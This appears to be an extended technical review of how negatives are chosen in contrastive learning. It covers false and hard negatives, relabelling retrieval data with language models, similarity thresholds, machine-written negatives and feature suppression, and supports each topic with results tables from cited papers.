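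| | Arora and colleagues; Ash and colleagues | Awasthi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Upper bound on later loss for any encoder | Later loss of the encoder with the lowest contrastive loss |
| Available encoders | May be limited | Any function |
| Length of embeddings | May vary | Fixed at 1 |
| Training data | Finite data allowed | Unlimited |

Awasthi and colleagues point out that the contrastive loss keeps growing as negatives are added, even for the best encoder, while the loss on a fixed classification task has a limit. A bound on the classification loss in terms of the contrastive loss can therefore become uninformative. They also object that the constructed examples compare selected encoders rather than the best possible one, and sometimes depend on embeddings of varying length.

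Their own result depends on all classes being equally frequent. When some classes are much rarer than others, the best embedding can change, as in minority collapse. They conjecture that more negatives still do no harm in this case. To test this, they computed the best embeddings for three to nine classes with random frequencies. Loss on later predictions fell steadily as the number of negatives, K, increased in 22 of 28 cases. In the other six it rose at some points, which they attribute to numerical error.

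On CIFAR-10, with positives drawn from the same class, accuracy rose steadily as the number of negatives increased from 1 to 512. On CIFAR-100, the average similarity between class means was 0.003, close to the predicted −0.01. However, a typical image's embedding was about 42 degrees from its class mean, so the classes had not shrunk to points.

A limited encoder may explain the decline on text. Ash and colleagues represented each sentence as a weighted average of word embeddings, which cannot map every sentence of an article to the same point. Some spread within classes is then unavoidable, and collisions make it more harmful. The measured declines are small, about one or two percentage points, and Awasthi and colleagues suspect that some are noise. There is little evidence for using fewer negatives to avoid collisions when pretraining on images, while removing false negatives has a clearer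 benefit.

### Finding false negatives without labels

Identifying false negatives requires an encoder that already places similar examples close together, but false negatives interfere with training such an encoder. Detection methods deal with this by using embeddings from the partly trained encoder.

To find false negatives, Huynh and colleagues compare each negative with eight extra views of the anchor's image. If the anchor shows a dog from the side, a photograph of another dog's face may look unlike it but much like another crop of the anchor's image. The program scores each negative by its highest similarity to any of the extra views and marks the top few as false. It can then leave them out of the loss (elimination) or treat them as additional positives (attraction).

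After 100 epochs of pretraining on ImageNet, SimCLR scored 66.41% on a linear probe. Removing suspected matches from the negatives (elimination) raised this to 67.43%, and treating them as positives (attraction) raised it to 68.16%. In some settings, leaving out two of the 8,190 negatives improved accuracy by as much as one point. By the end of training, about 40% of the negatives that the method flagged as matches shared the anchor image's class, compared with 0.1% of negatives picked at random.

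Using true labels to find the false negatives improved on SimCLR by 8.18 points. Huynh and colleagues report a gain of 4.01 points without labels, about half as much. Of that gain, 2.09 points came from multi-crop, which adds more views of each image as positives and doesn't require detecting false negatives, and the other 1.92 came from their detector.

Chen, Hung and colleagues (2021), in *Incremental False Negative Detection for Contrastive Learning*, search for false negatives across the whole collection instead of within one batch. After each pass through the data, their program clusters all the images by their embeddings and treats any two images in the same cluster as a false negative pair. Because early clusters are unreliable, the program first accepts only the most confident assignments and gradually adds the rest. On CIFAR-100, this raised accuracy from 71.5% to 74.0%. Accepting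 every assignment from the start gave 71.3%, slightly worse than training without false negative detection.

Attraction, which had worked better than elimination for Huynh and colleagues, lowered the score to 70.2%. In that run, the clusters flagged a reported 28.6% of the false negatives but also 1.09% of the true ones. Because CIFAR-100 has 99 true negatives for every false one, only about a fifth of the images that the loss pulled together were of the same class, which probably explains the lower score. Elimination is safer because leaving out a true negative has little effect, while attracting one trains the encoder to match images of different classes.

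### More categories, fewer collisions, a larger gap

Chen, Hung and colleagues found that false negatives matter more in a collection with many categories, even though collisions are rarer. They compared SimCLR with SupCon, a contrastive method that uses labels to avoid false negatives, and varied the number of categories by merging ImageNet's classes into broader ones. The last column, calculated from their results, shows how many more errors SimCLR made than SupCon.

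| Categories | SimCLR accuracy | SupCon accuracy | Gap (points) | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 93.9% | 96.1% | 2.2 | 56% |
| 36 | 86.0% | 89.2% | 3.2 | 30% |
| 206 | 75.3% | 79.3% | 4.0 | 19% |
| 486 | 71.6% | 76.3% | 4.7 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 65.1% | 71.5% | 6.4 | 22% |

The gap also grew from 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 to 4.7 on CIFAR-100. Chen, Hung and colleagues conclude that false negatives do more damage in datasets with more categories. This may be because fine categories differ only slightly, so even a little scattering causes errors.

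The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. SupCon uses false negatives as positives instead of just leaving them out, so part of the gap comes from the benefit of labelled matches. Finer labels also give SupCon more information. The trend depends on the measure too, since the gap is largest with nine categories when calculated relative to SupCon's errors. It is safer to conclude only that false negatives remain a problem even when they are rare. With all 1,000 categories, the clustering method raised SimCLR's accuracy from 65.1% to 68.4% without labels, about halfway to SupCon's accuracy.

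### A threshold for each image

A small batch may contain no false negatives for one anchor and several for another, so a method that marks a fixed number of negatives as false in every batch will often be wrong. Clustering the whole collection avoids this but takes extra computation. *Discovering Global False Negatives On the Fly for Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (Balmaseda, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GloFND, which instead learns a similarity threshold for each image.

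The user chooses a share α, such as 1%. Whenever an image serves as an anchor, the program checks what share of its negatives in the batch have a similarity to it above the image's current threshold. The program raises the threshold slightly if that share is above α and lowers it if the share is below α. Over many batches, the threshold settles near the level that only the most similar 1% of the whole collection exceed. The loss then leaves out any negative above the threshold. Training starts without this step, for the first 70 of 200 passes in the main experiment, because early similarities reflect content poorly.

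Balmaseda and colleagues added GloFND to SogCLR, a contrastive method designed for small batches, and tested it on 100 ImageNet classes with a batch size of 128. They compared it with Huynh and colleagues' method (FNC in the table), but ran that method with one extra view instead of eight. Precision is the share of negatives marked as false that really were false negatives. F1 combines precision with the share of all false negatives that the method found.

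| | SogCLR | With FNC | With GloFND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | – | 27.57% | 48.40% |
| F1 | – | 36.42% | 53.10% |
| Accuracy, all labels | 76.55% | 77.12% | 77.59% |
| Accuracy, 0.1% of labels | 34.94% | 36.11% | 37.38% |
| Average on eight other collections | 62.67% | 63.40% | 64.31% |

GloFND added only about 2% to the training time. Its gains are modest, partly because more than half of the negatives it removed were true negatives. Some of those may have been useful, since close but correct negatives can teach fine distinctions. The value of α also matched the data, which had 100 equally common classes, so 1% of negatives were false. Someone with an unlabelled collection would have to guess that share or tune it on a later task.

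The benefit was smaller with images and captions. After pretraining on about three million pairs, GloFND raised SogCLR's average over 38 zero-shot tasks from 24.87% to 25.37%, while FNC lowered it to 24.55%. GloFND also raised the average of another baseline, FastCLIP, from 24.76% to 25.37%, but lowered its score for matching images with text from 30.36% to 30.22%.

### Whether a negative is false depends on the task

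All these evaluations count a negative as false if it shares the anchor's label in a particular dataset. For a different task, different negatives may count as false. *Sample-Specific Debiasing for Better Image-Text Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows this with encoders pretrained on about 234,000 chest X-rays and their reports. One task was to detect five common conditions, such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart. Another was retrieval, which meant finding the X-ray region that a report sentence describes, or the sentence that describes a given region.

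Two X-rays that both show pneumonia should count as a match for detection but not for retrieval, where the encoder has to tell one patient's findings from another's. Wang and colleagues applied the debiased loss with different assumed class frequencies and compared it with other corrections. In the table, AUC measures detection, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The median rank is the typical position of the correct item in the retrieval results, so lower is better.

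| Correction | Detection (AUC) | Retrieval (median rank) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 115 |
| Remove negatives that share a labelled condition | 0.86 | 113 |
| Debiased loss, assumed frequency 0.05 | 0.80 | 104 |
| Debiased loss, assumed frequency 0.1 | 0.85 | 111 |
| Debiased loss, frequency estimated for each sentence | 0.86 | 104 |

Removing negatives with the same labelled condition greatly improved detection but hardly helped retrieval. With the debiased loss, the higher assumed frequency worked better for detection and the lower one for retrieval.

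The method in the last row estimates a separate frequency for each sentence from the probability that a language model assigns to it. Common statements get a large correction and rare ones a small correction. This method achieved the best result on both tasks, but it relies on the assumption that a sentence's wording indicates how common the finding is. "Heart is enlarged" and "Cardiomegaly" mean the same thing, but a language model may give them quite different probabilities. Wang and colleagues could not check the assumption directly, because that would require a defined set of classes and labels for the sentences.

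Balmaseda and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit of removing false negatives depends on how the downstream task defines them. For example, pushing the embeddings of two different beagles apart is a mistake if the encoder will be used to identify dog breeds, but correct if it will be used to find a particular lost beagle.

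## Negatives that are very close to the anchor

A picture of a foxhound is a true negative for a picture of a beagle, and telling the two breeds apart takes finer features than telling a beagle from a bus. A hard negative is one whose embedding lies close to the anchor's. The InfoNCE loss pushes hardest on these, as in the opening example, while distant negatives contribute almost nothing, so the encoder learns little from a batch that contains only distant ones.

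The negatives closest to the anchor are the most likely to be false negatives, items that actually share the anchor's class, and picking them becomes riskier as the encoder improves. Suppose 1% of a collection shares the anchor's class, and 30% of those items have a similarity to the anchor above 0.7, as do 0.1% of all other items. Above 0.7, same-class items then make up 0.3% of the collection and other items about 0.1%, so 75% of the apparent negatives in that range are false. If more training changes the two rates to 60% and 0.05%, the false share rises to 92%.

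Kim, Shim and Lee (2025), in *FALCON*, measured false negatives while pretraining on images and captions, using an existing model to identify them. When they filled batches with the most similar candidates, the false negative rate was much higher, and the risk grew as training went on. With candidates from the middle of the similarity range or below, the rate fell during training.

### Weighting negatives by similarity

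Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, start from two requirements. A negative should belong to a different class from the anchor, and the encoder should currently place it near the anchor. To meet the second requirement, they sample negatives with a probability proportional to

exp(β · s/t²)

where s is the cosine similarity to the anchor, t is the temperature and β is a constant that sets the hardness. (Their embeddings have length 1/t, which is where the t² comes from.) At β = 0 every negative counts equally, and larger values favour the nearest ones. In practice the program draws no new samples. It reweights the negatives already in the batch, which takes two extra lines of code and no noticeable computing time.

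Take a beagle as the anchor, a temperature of 0.5 and three candidates. The table shows how the weight shifts as β rises.

| Candidate | Similarity | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another beagle (false negative) | 0.7 | 33% | 52% | 66% | 83% |
| Foxhound | 0.5 | 33% | 35% | 30% | 17% |
| Bus | 0.0 | 33% | 13% | 4% | 0.3% |

The weight first moves from the bus to both dogs, then from the foxhound, which is the useful negative, to the other beagle. The concentration is even stronger in training because these weights multiply the exponentials already in the loss.

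To meet the first requirement, Robinson and colleagues use the same correction as the debiased loss, which subtracts the expected contribution of the anchor's own class. At β = 0 the two methods are identical. The correction assumes that the anchor's class holds the same share τ of the weight at every β. In the example, the other beagle's actual share grows from 33% to 83%, so a correction set for 33% can subtract too little.

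In Robinson and colleagues' image experiments, accuracy fell when β, which controls how strongly training favours negatives close to the anchor, was raised too far. When they used labels to pick positives from the anchor's class, accuracy rose with β until it levelled off. They conclude that large values of β lower accuracy because distorted copies of the anchor represent its class poorly, which leaves the correction for same-class negatives incomplete. That is plausible, but same-class positives also pull a class together directly, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the correction.

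The method works well at moderate settings. With 510 negatives per anchor, it beat SimCLR by 7.3 points on STL10 and 3 points on CIFAR-100, and the debiased loss by 3.2 and 1.9 points. On STL10, it needed 60 passes through the data to match the accuracy SimCLR reached in 400. The weighting alone and the correction alone gave similar accuracy on that dataset, and combining them did best. On CIFAR-10, a slight gain disappeared as the number of negatives grew. For sentence embeddings, the correction caused numerical problems, so the researchers used only the weighting, which matched or beat the baseline on five of six tasks.

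### Mined negatives in text search

The effects of hard negatives are best measured in text search. A retriever is an encoder that embeds queries and passages in the same space, and a search returns the passages nearest to the query. To mine hard negatives, developers run each training query through an existing search system and take the top-ranked passages that nobody has labelled as relevant.

Developers often introduce mined hard negatives in a second contrastive stage. In the first stage, the encoder learns from loosely matched pairs, such as a title and the text beneath it, and the other passages in the batch serve as negatives. The survey *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) explains that the encoder would not yet benefit from hard negatives at this point. The second stage is a form of fine-tuning, but it produces the encoder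 that other developers reuse, so its faults spread the same way pretraining faults do.

The survey compares results on MS MARCO, a large collection of search questions and passages. The measure is the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the first relevant passage, with a score of zero if none is in the top ten. Retrievers trained with negatives from the batch scored 0.261. Negatives mined by keyword matching raised this to 0.299, and negatives that the retriever itself mined repeatedly during training raised it to 0.330. A system called RocketQA, which also filtered out suspected false negatives, reached 0.370. These figures come from different papers and partly from different models, so the last gain in particular may be partly due to a stronger model.

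MS MARCO is prone to false negatives because human assessors looked at only a few passages per query and marked the relevant ones, while training treats every other passage in the collection as irrelevant. According to Wischounig and colleagues, the RocketQA paper estimated that 70% of the top-ranked unlabelled passages were relevant.

### Relabelling with language models

In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used language models to check the mined negatives in seven widely used training datasets, which together contain about 680,000 items. Each item has a query, one or more passages labelled as relevant and, in most of the datasets, 13 to 25 mined negatives. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, compared every negative with the query and the labelled passages. GPT-4o, which is more expensive, then rechecked the items that GPT-4o-mini had flagged.

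The share of MS MARCO items with at least one false negative is up to 56% in the paper's text but 67% (326,301 of 485,823) in its table. The table is probably right, because its counts agree with the paper's separate figure that 91.6% of all affected items are in MS MARCO. By the same counts, about a third of the items are affected in Natural Questions and FiQA, but only 6% in HotpotQA and 3% in SciDocsRR. Of the affected items, 58% have a single false negative.

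Thakur and colleagues tested three remedies by fine-tuning retrievers on each version of the data. They scored the results with nDCG@10, a measure that rewards placing relevant passages near the top of the first ten results:

DCG = Σ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for ranks i = 1 to 10

Here relᵢ is the relevance of the passage at rank i, and nDCG@10 is the DCG divided by the highest DCG any ordering could achieve. If a query has one relevant passage, the score is 1 when that passage comes first, 0.5 when it comes third and 0 when it is outside the top ten. The table shows one average over 16 datasets from BEIR, a benchmark of varied search tasks, and another over the seven of these that were not used in fine-tuning. E5 is a small retriever with 110 million parameters, and Qwen2.5-7B is a language model adapted for retrieval.

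| Treatment of false negatives | E5, all 16 | E5, 7 unseen | Qwen2.5-7B, all 16 | Qwen2.5-7B, 7 unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.508 | 0.425 | 0.504 | 0.441 |
| Drop the whole training item | 0.506 | 0.423 | – | – |
| Drop only the false negatives | 0.511 | 0.431 | 0.502 | 0.433 |
| Relabel them as positives | 0.515 | 0.445 | 0.518 | 0.454 |

Relabelling helped both retrievers, most of all on unseen datasets. For E5, the gain on those datasets is 2.0 points in the paper's table, although it is 3.2 in the text. E5's score on Robust04, a collection of news articles, rose from 0.442 to 0.497, which accounts for about 40% of that gain. Relabelling also made some results worse. On Climate-FEVER, which tests claims about the climate, E5's score fell from 0.391 to 0.367.

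Removing the false negatives barely helped E5 and slightly hurt the larger model, so the benefit of relabelling seems to come mainly from the extra positives. MS MARCO has only 1.1 labelled passages per query on average, and a second or third correct passage gives the retriever other examples of how to answer the same question. In earlier work on images, treating false negatives as positives (attraction) beat removing them (elimination) for Huynh and colleagues, but not for Chen, Hung and colleagues.

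The language models also mislabel some true negatives as positives. For the query "Which is a food magazine, Latin Mass Magazine or Saveur?", GPT-4o labelled a passage about a third magazine, *Food & Wine*, as relevant. On 670 query–passage pairs that people also judged, agreement with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.39 for GPT-4o and 0.32 for GPT-4o-mini, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is full agreement. The remedy therefore works even though the labels are quite noisy. Sometimes the original label is wrong. For a query asking when the top professional ice hockey league was founded, the passage labelled as relevant gives 1997, the year one of its teams was established, while a mined "negative" gives the correct year, 1917.

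Thakur and colleagues improved E5 by discarding data before they relabelled any. Dropping eight of the 15 datasets in a collection of 1.6 million items raised the average score on 14 BEIR datasets from 0.519 to 0.529. Dropping only ELI5 raised it to 0.525. They chose which datasets to drop partly based on BEIR scores, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated. It also doesn't show that the dropped datasets were harmful because of false negatives.

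### A cheaper labeller, and one that is too weak

*ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the commercial models with an open one, Qwen3-32B, and gives it a different task. For each passage, the model first copies out the words that answer the query, or reports that there are none. It then ranks these extracts by how directly they answer the query. Passages that rank above the labelled positive become positives. The method removes passages that rank below it but still contain some answer, because they are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, and keeps passages without an answer as negatives.

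With this data, E5 scored 0.521 on the 16 BEIR datasets and 0.446 on the seven unseen ones, slightly above Thakur and colleagues' 0.515 and 0.445. The paper's baseline scores for E5 are identical to Thakur and colleagues' on all 16 datasets, which suggests that Choi and colleagues copied them instead of training the baseline again. If so, other details of training could explain part of the difference. The results for a second retriever, based on the language model Mistral-7B, are better evidence. Its score rose from 0.546 to 0.554.

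How much each step contributes is also uncertain. The E5 scores for relabelling without filtering match, on every dataset, the scores that Thakur and colleagues reported for removing the false negatives that GPT-4o-mini found. Because that is a different treatment, the scores can't be used to judge what relabelling adds. On the Mistral retriever, filtering alone gave 0.547 and relabelling alone gave 0.551, so most of the gain came from relabelling.

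A weak labeller can make the data worse. When Qwen3-8B relabelled the data instead of Qwen3-32B, E5 scored 0.501, below the 0.508 it scored with untreated data. Out of ten mined negatives per query, the smaller model turned 3.1 into positives and discarded 3.9, leaving only three. The larger model turned 1.6 into positives and discarded 2.2. Yet the smaller model's agreement with people was only modestly lower, with a kappa of 0.31 against 0.37. Checking the labels alone might not have revealed the problem, so the resulting retriever needs to be tested as well.

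### The 95% rule

Running a language model over every candidate takes a lot of compute, so many developers use a simple threshold instead. They discard any mined negative whose similarity to the query is above 95% of the positive's similarity, then keep the most similar of the rest. If the positive scores 0.80, the limit is 0.76, so they discard a passage that scores 0.78.

The rule comes from NVIDIA's NV-Retriever (2024), and the company still uses it. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (Moreira, Ak and colleagues, 2026) used it to train models that search images of document pages. The largest of these ranked first on ViDoRe V3, a benchmark for that task, in February 2026. The models combine many techniques, so their ranking is only weak evidence that the rule helps. Choi and colleagues tested the rule more directly by applying it to E5's training data. The average score was 0.511 with the rule and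 0.508 without any treatment.

A threshold can only catch false negatives that score high. Thakur and colleagues object that using one means assuming all false negatives do so and ignoring how much scores vary from one item to the next. A passage that answers the query in unfamiliar words may score 0.70 and remain as a negative. A passage with the right topic but the wrong year may score 0.78 and be discarded, although this kind of near miss would have been the most useful negative. The threshold also depends on the labelled passage's score. If that passage is a poor answer and scores only 0.50, the rule discards everything above 0.475, including most of the hard negatives.

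Fixed thresholds have the same weakness with images and captions. Kim, Shim and Lee studied methods that select the most similar candidates and filter them by a pretrained model's matching score. Such models tend to give high scores to simple captions, which fit many pictures, but often give low scores to complex captions even when they are correct. A threshold strict enough to catch correct matches for complex captions discards too many candidates for simple ones. With a badly chosen threshold, up to 60% of the negatives were false.

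### Choosing the hardness for each anchor

Kim and colleagues' method, FALCON, learns how similar the negatives should be to the anchor. A small network takes the distribution of an anchor's similarities to the candidates and outputs a level between 0, the least similar candidate, and 1, the most similar. The program adds the candidate at that level to the batch, treats it as the next anchor and repeats the process until the batch is full.

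The contrastive loss is a bad measure of the small network's success, because the easiest way to reduce it is to choose easy negatives. Kim and colleagues instead reward the network when a batch makes the model better at a second training task, in which it fills in missing words of a caption with the help of the picture. In one test, the model ranked a correct caption first for 61.7% of pictures with this reward and 57.6% with a reward based on the losses that use negatives.

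The next table compares FALCON with fixed levels of hardness. All the models were pretrained on COCO, a collection of photographs with several captions each. The columns show how often a correct caption for a given picture, or the correct picture for a given caption, came first or in the first ten results.

| Choice of negatives | Caption first | Caption in top ten | Picture first | Picture in top ten |
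|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least similar (level 0) | 18.9% | 72.9% | 20.2% | 74.7% |
| Middle (level 0.5) | 58.8% | 91.3% | 44.7% | 83.3% |
| Most similar (level 1) | 60.6% | 89.1% | 44.6% | 77.7% |
| FALCON | 62.3% | 92.3% | 46.2% | 83.6% |

Very easy negatives did by far the most damage. Compared with negatives of medium difficulty, the hardest ones slightly improved the choice of the top caption but pushed many correct pictures out of the top ten. A test that checked only the top result would have missed this loss. Kim and colleagues attribute the harm to false negatives. FALCON avoided the loss, but its top-ten results were only a little better than those from using negatives of medium difficulty.

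FALCON used very similar negatives early in training and less similar ones later. This order contradicts the paper's opening argument that early embeddings are too unreliable for hard negatives and that later ones allow harder choices. But it is consistent with the arithmetic above, in which a better encoder places more false negatives among the nearest items. The direction of the schedule may not matter much. Schedules that steadily raised or lowered the level for all anchors put a correct caption first for 58.3% and 59.1% of pictures, about the same as the fixed middle level. Learning one level per batch gave 58.8%, while learning a separate level for each anchor gave 61.7%, so most of the benefit comes from treating anchors differently.

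The advantage was smaller on a larger, noisier collection of about four million images. After fine-tuning, FALCON ranked a correct caption first for 78.7% of pictures, compared with 78.0% for MAFA, a method that relabels false negatives with a pretrained model. When Kim and colleagues added FALCON to SigLIP 2, caption search improved by three points, but picture search ranked the correct picture first no more often than before.

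### Passages written to be wrong

All these methods choose negatives from existing items. A language model can instead write a new one, for example a passage that resembles the correct answer but gives the wrong date. If the model follows its instructions, the passage can't be a false negative. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested such passages in *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (June 2026) and found that they can do more harm than mislabelled ones.

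A small retriever was trained on about 10,000 queries from each of four datasets, including a Chinese translation of MS MARCO. Most configurations used 15 real passages per query as negatives, and some added three passages written by a language model. The scores are nDCG@10 multiplied by 100.

| Negatives | Chinese MS MARCO | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 random | 66.5 | 54.5 | 76.7 | 53.6 |
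| 15 mined | 68.8 | 55.9 | 77.2 | 56.8 |
| Written only | 0.0 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 15 mined and 3 written | 69.3 | 55.4 | 74.3 | 53.2 |
| CausalNeg (their method) | 71.8 | 57.2 | 78.2 | 59.0 |

A retriever trained only on machine-written negatives was useless. It could lower the loss by separating machine-written passages from real ones, without learning to tell real passages apart. Adding three machine-written negatives to 15 mined ones lowered scores on three of the four datasets. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, training on the mixture gave lower scores than training on random negatives, so the addition cancelled the entire benefit of mining.

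To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues first embedded the passages for 2,000 queries with an existing encoder and grouped them by similarity. About 24% of the written negatives fell into clusters that contained no other kind of text. Queries, correct passages and mined negatives never formed such clusters. The passages in these clusters tended to be vague background text or to drift off topic. The better ones among the written negatives kept the topic and changed a specific fact, such as a name or date.

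At the start of training, each machine-written negative had an average softmax weight of 0.058, more than a mined one. By the last checkpoint this had fallen to 0.00004, while mined negatives kept a substantial weight. The fall applies to the written negatives as a whole, not only to the 24% in separate clusters. The retriever had evidently learned to recognize them by some feature of machine-written text, and after that they contributed little to training.

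Zhang and colleagues also argue that the written negatives continue to disrupt training, because their gradient remained up to 1.42 times as large as that of the mined ones while pointing in a less relevant direction. This is harder to accept, because the InfoNCE gradient on a negative shrinks with its softmax weight. A thousandfold drop in weight should therefore leave very little gradient unless the similarities have become far more sensitive to changes in the encoder. A later comparison in the same paper gives a ratio of 0.58. The scores clearly show that the written negatives harm retrieval, but exactly how they do so is unclear.

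The proposed remedy, CausalNeg, has two parts. In the first, a language model lists the requirements that a correct passage meets, then writes a passage that breaks exactly one of them, in the style of real passages from the collection. This reduced the share of written negatives in separate clusters from 24% to 3%. The second part adds a term to the loss that spreads the written negatives over a range of similarities, so that the model can no longer identify them by similarity alone. On TriviaQA, adding this term to the original written negatives raised the score from 53.2 to 57.1. The improved negatives scored 57.6 without the term and 59.0 with it. Either part alone undoes the damage, and the combination is clearly better than mining alone.

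### Altered captions that are still true

Machine-written negatives can also be false negatives. To teach an encoder about colours, materials or moods, developers often change one word of a caption and use the result as a negative. Kong, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *FineGen* that a language model that never sees the picture may change "a happy dog" to "a playful dog", which can be just as true. The loss then pushes the picture away from a correct description. Because the captions differ by one word, the altered one also starts out very close to the picture, so it receives a large share of the push.

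In FineGen, one model with access to the picture writes the altered caption, a second checks that the new word is false, and a third corrects any captions that fail. Kong and colleagues used this method to produce more than 147,000 negatives for ImageNet pictures, ten for each correct description, and report that 96.7% of the attributes were valid. If that rate applies to each negative independently, about 28% of the descriptions have at least one faulty negative among their ten. Fine-tuning on the data still raised accuracy by 14.4% on the hard part of a benchmark for fine visual details.

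### Hard negatives that drift away

A hard negative may also become easy during training. In ordinary CLIP training, each caption is the positive for one picture, which pulls it back towards the pictures. An item added only as a negative has no such pull, so training may push it away from all the pictures.

In *BindCLIP*, Qiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the result in drug discovery. Their encoders place molecules near the protein pockets (cavities on a protein's surface) they bind to, so that a search can pick promising drugs from a large library. For each molecule known to bind, they mined chemically similar molecules from a library of a million to use as negatives. To limit false negatives, they simulated how well each candidate fits the pocket and discarded any that seemed to fit better than the known binder.

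The mined molecules served as negatives for every pocket in the batch and as positives for none, so training pushed them away from every pocket. A two-dimensional map of the embeddings shows them gathered in a remote region of their own. At that distance they have almost no softmax weight, so the encoder only has to recognise that a molecule belongs to the remote group and no longer has to learn the small chemical differences they were meant to teach.

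Qiao and colleagues added a term to the loss that keeps the mined molecules near the binder they resemble:

max(0, s̄ − s_hard + δ)

Here s_hard is the similarity between a binder and the closest of its mined negatives, s̄ is the binder's average similarity to the other molecules in the batch, and δ is a small margin. The term is zero when s_hard is at least s̄ + δ. Otherwise it pulls the closest mined negative back toward the binder. The remote group no longer appears in the map of embeddings trained with this term.

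The effect on drug search is modest. On LIT-PCBA, a benchmark with experimentally confirmed results, training with the mined molecules gave a top 1% that contained 6.3 times as many active molecules as a random selection would. The figure was 5.9 with randomly chosen extra molecules and 5.7 with none. These differences are about as large as the variation between training runs, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the hard negatives from that of the term that holds them in place.

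## Negatives that are too easy

An easy negative differs from the anchor in some obvious way, such as being a daytime picture when the anchor was taken at night. If one such cue separates the anchor from every negative, an encoder can reach a low loss by representing only that cue. Tian and colleagues saw this kind of feature suppression when their encoder captured the background photograph but lost the digit moving in front of it. Feature suppression may also explain why the least similar negatives were so harmful in Kim and colleagues' experiments on COCO.

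Suppose a cue gives the positive a similarity of 1 to the anchor and each of 510 negatives a similarity of 0. At t = 0.1, the InfoNCE loss is log(1 + 510e^(−10)), or 0.023, compared with 6.24 for an encoder that gives every item the same embedding. Learning a second feature could therefore lower the loss by at most 0.023. The total push on the negatives is proportional to 1 − p₊, which has fallen from 0.998 to 0.023, so training has almost stopped.

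### Experiments with an added cue

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, added cues to pictures and controlled how much information they carried. In one design, each picture gets extra channels that hold a random binary number, unrelated to the picture's content and the same at every pixel. SimCLR's distortions do not change these channels, so two views of a picture always share the number. On handwritten digits, a few such bits were enough to ruin a linear probe's accuracy at naming the digit. Changing the contrastive loss or the batch size did not prevent this, and the damage was just as strong on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The encoder quickly learned the added bits and then stopped improving.

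The digit helps lower the loss only against negatives that share the anchor's number. On average, about 64 of 510 negatives share a three-bit number, but only 0.5 share a ten-bit one. Each extra bit halves the count, so a developer would have to double the batch size to compensate. The falling count doesn't explain why just two or three bits do damage, since dozens of useful negatives remain. The same bits did little harm to a variational autoencoder, a network that learns by reconstructing its input.

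Another design places two digits on one canvas. The first is always 20 pixels wide, and the width of the second varies. The table gives a probe's accuracy on the small digit, in percent.

| Width of the other digit | 20 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| SimCLR, t = 0.05 | 97.8 | 96.5 | 88.5 | 39.9 |
| SimCLR, t = 0.2 | 98.7 | 87.5 | 24.9 | 20.3 |

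An untrained network scores about 17%, so at t = 0.2 SimCLR learned almost nothing about the small digit when the image also contained a large one. Accuracy on the larger digit never fell below 97%. The lower temperature delayed the drop in accuracy on the small digit, probably because training then mainly pushes each image away from its nearest negatives, which tend to contain a similar large digit.

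Chen, Luo and Li acknowledge that these pictures are artificial. In ordinary photographs, colour has the same effect when developers leave out colour distortions, and traces left by the camera can have it too.

### Why the lowest loss does not settle what an encoder learns

More training would not necessarily help. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, proved that an encoder can discard a feature and still reach the lowest possible InfoNCE loss. With very many negatives, the loss is lowest when the two embeddings in each positive pair coincide and the embeddings as a whole spread evenly over the sphere. Suppose colour and shape vary independently, and the values of each spread evenly over a sphere of the same dimension as the embedding sphere. An encoder that outputs only the colour meets both conditions, and so does one that outputs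 only the shape. Real features are rarely so regular, but the example shows that the loss can be equally low whichever feature the encoder keeps.

An encoder can lower its contrastive loss with any features that separate the negatives, and in practice it tends to learn simple ones. Robinson and colleagues trained 33 SimCLR encoders with different settings on pictures that varied in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower loss were better at predicting colour and worse at predicting shape and texture. Making the comparisons harder, by lowering the temperature or giving more weight to negatives close to the anchor, improved shape and texture predictions but made colour predictions worse.

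A second proof explains this trade-off. If the anchor, the positive and all the negatives share a feature, every encoder that minimizes the loss discards that feature, because it doesn't help distinguish the positive from the negatives. A developer who holds an easy cue constant to make it useless for matching may therefore cause the encoder to discard it.

*Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) analyses a linear encoder with a related contrastive loss to explain why training tends to end at an encoder that keeps the easy features. When the embedding has too few dimensions for all the features, some of the encoders with the lowest loss still represent the feature that a later task needs, but the one with the smallest weights keeps only the features that vary most across the data. Gradient descent tends to find simple solutions of this kind,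 and it did so in the paper's numerical experiments.

Larger embeddings should then help. Xue and colleagues added one random bit to CIFAR-100 pictures and trained networks of three widths. Accuracy on the 100 classes was 11.7% for the narrowest network, 34.1% for the middle one and 38.5% for the widest. A wider network can also learn more in general, so embedding size may not account for the whole gain.

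Their other theorem describes a case where no embedding is large enough. It applies when an irrelevant feature takes a very large number of values and the distortions leave it intact while slightly altering the useful one. In their experiments on handwritten digits, larger embeddings did not help once the added number had 15 bits. The remedy is a distortion that disrupts the irrelevant feature. Adding a loss that uses labels also helps, and raised digit accuracy from 61.2% to 79.4% in one test with random bits, but pretraining is supposed to avoid the need for labels.

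### Spoken words and tone of voice

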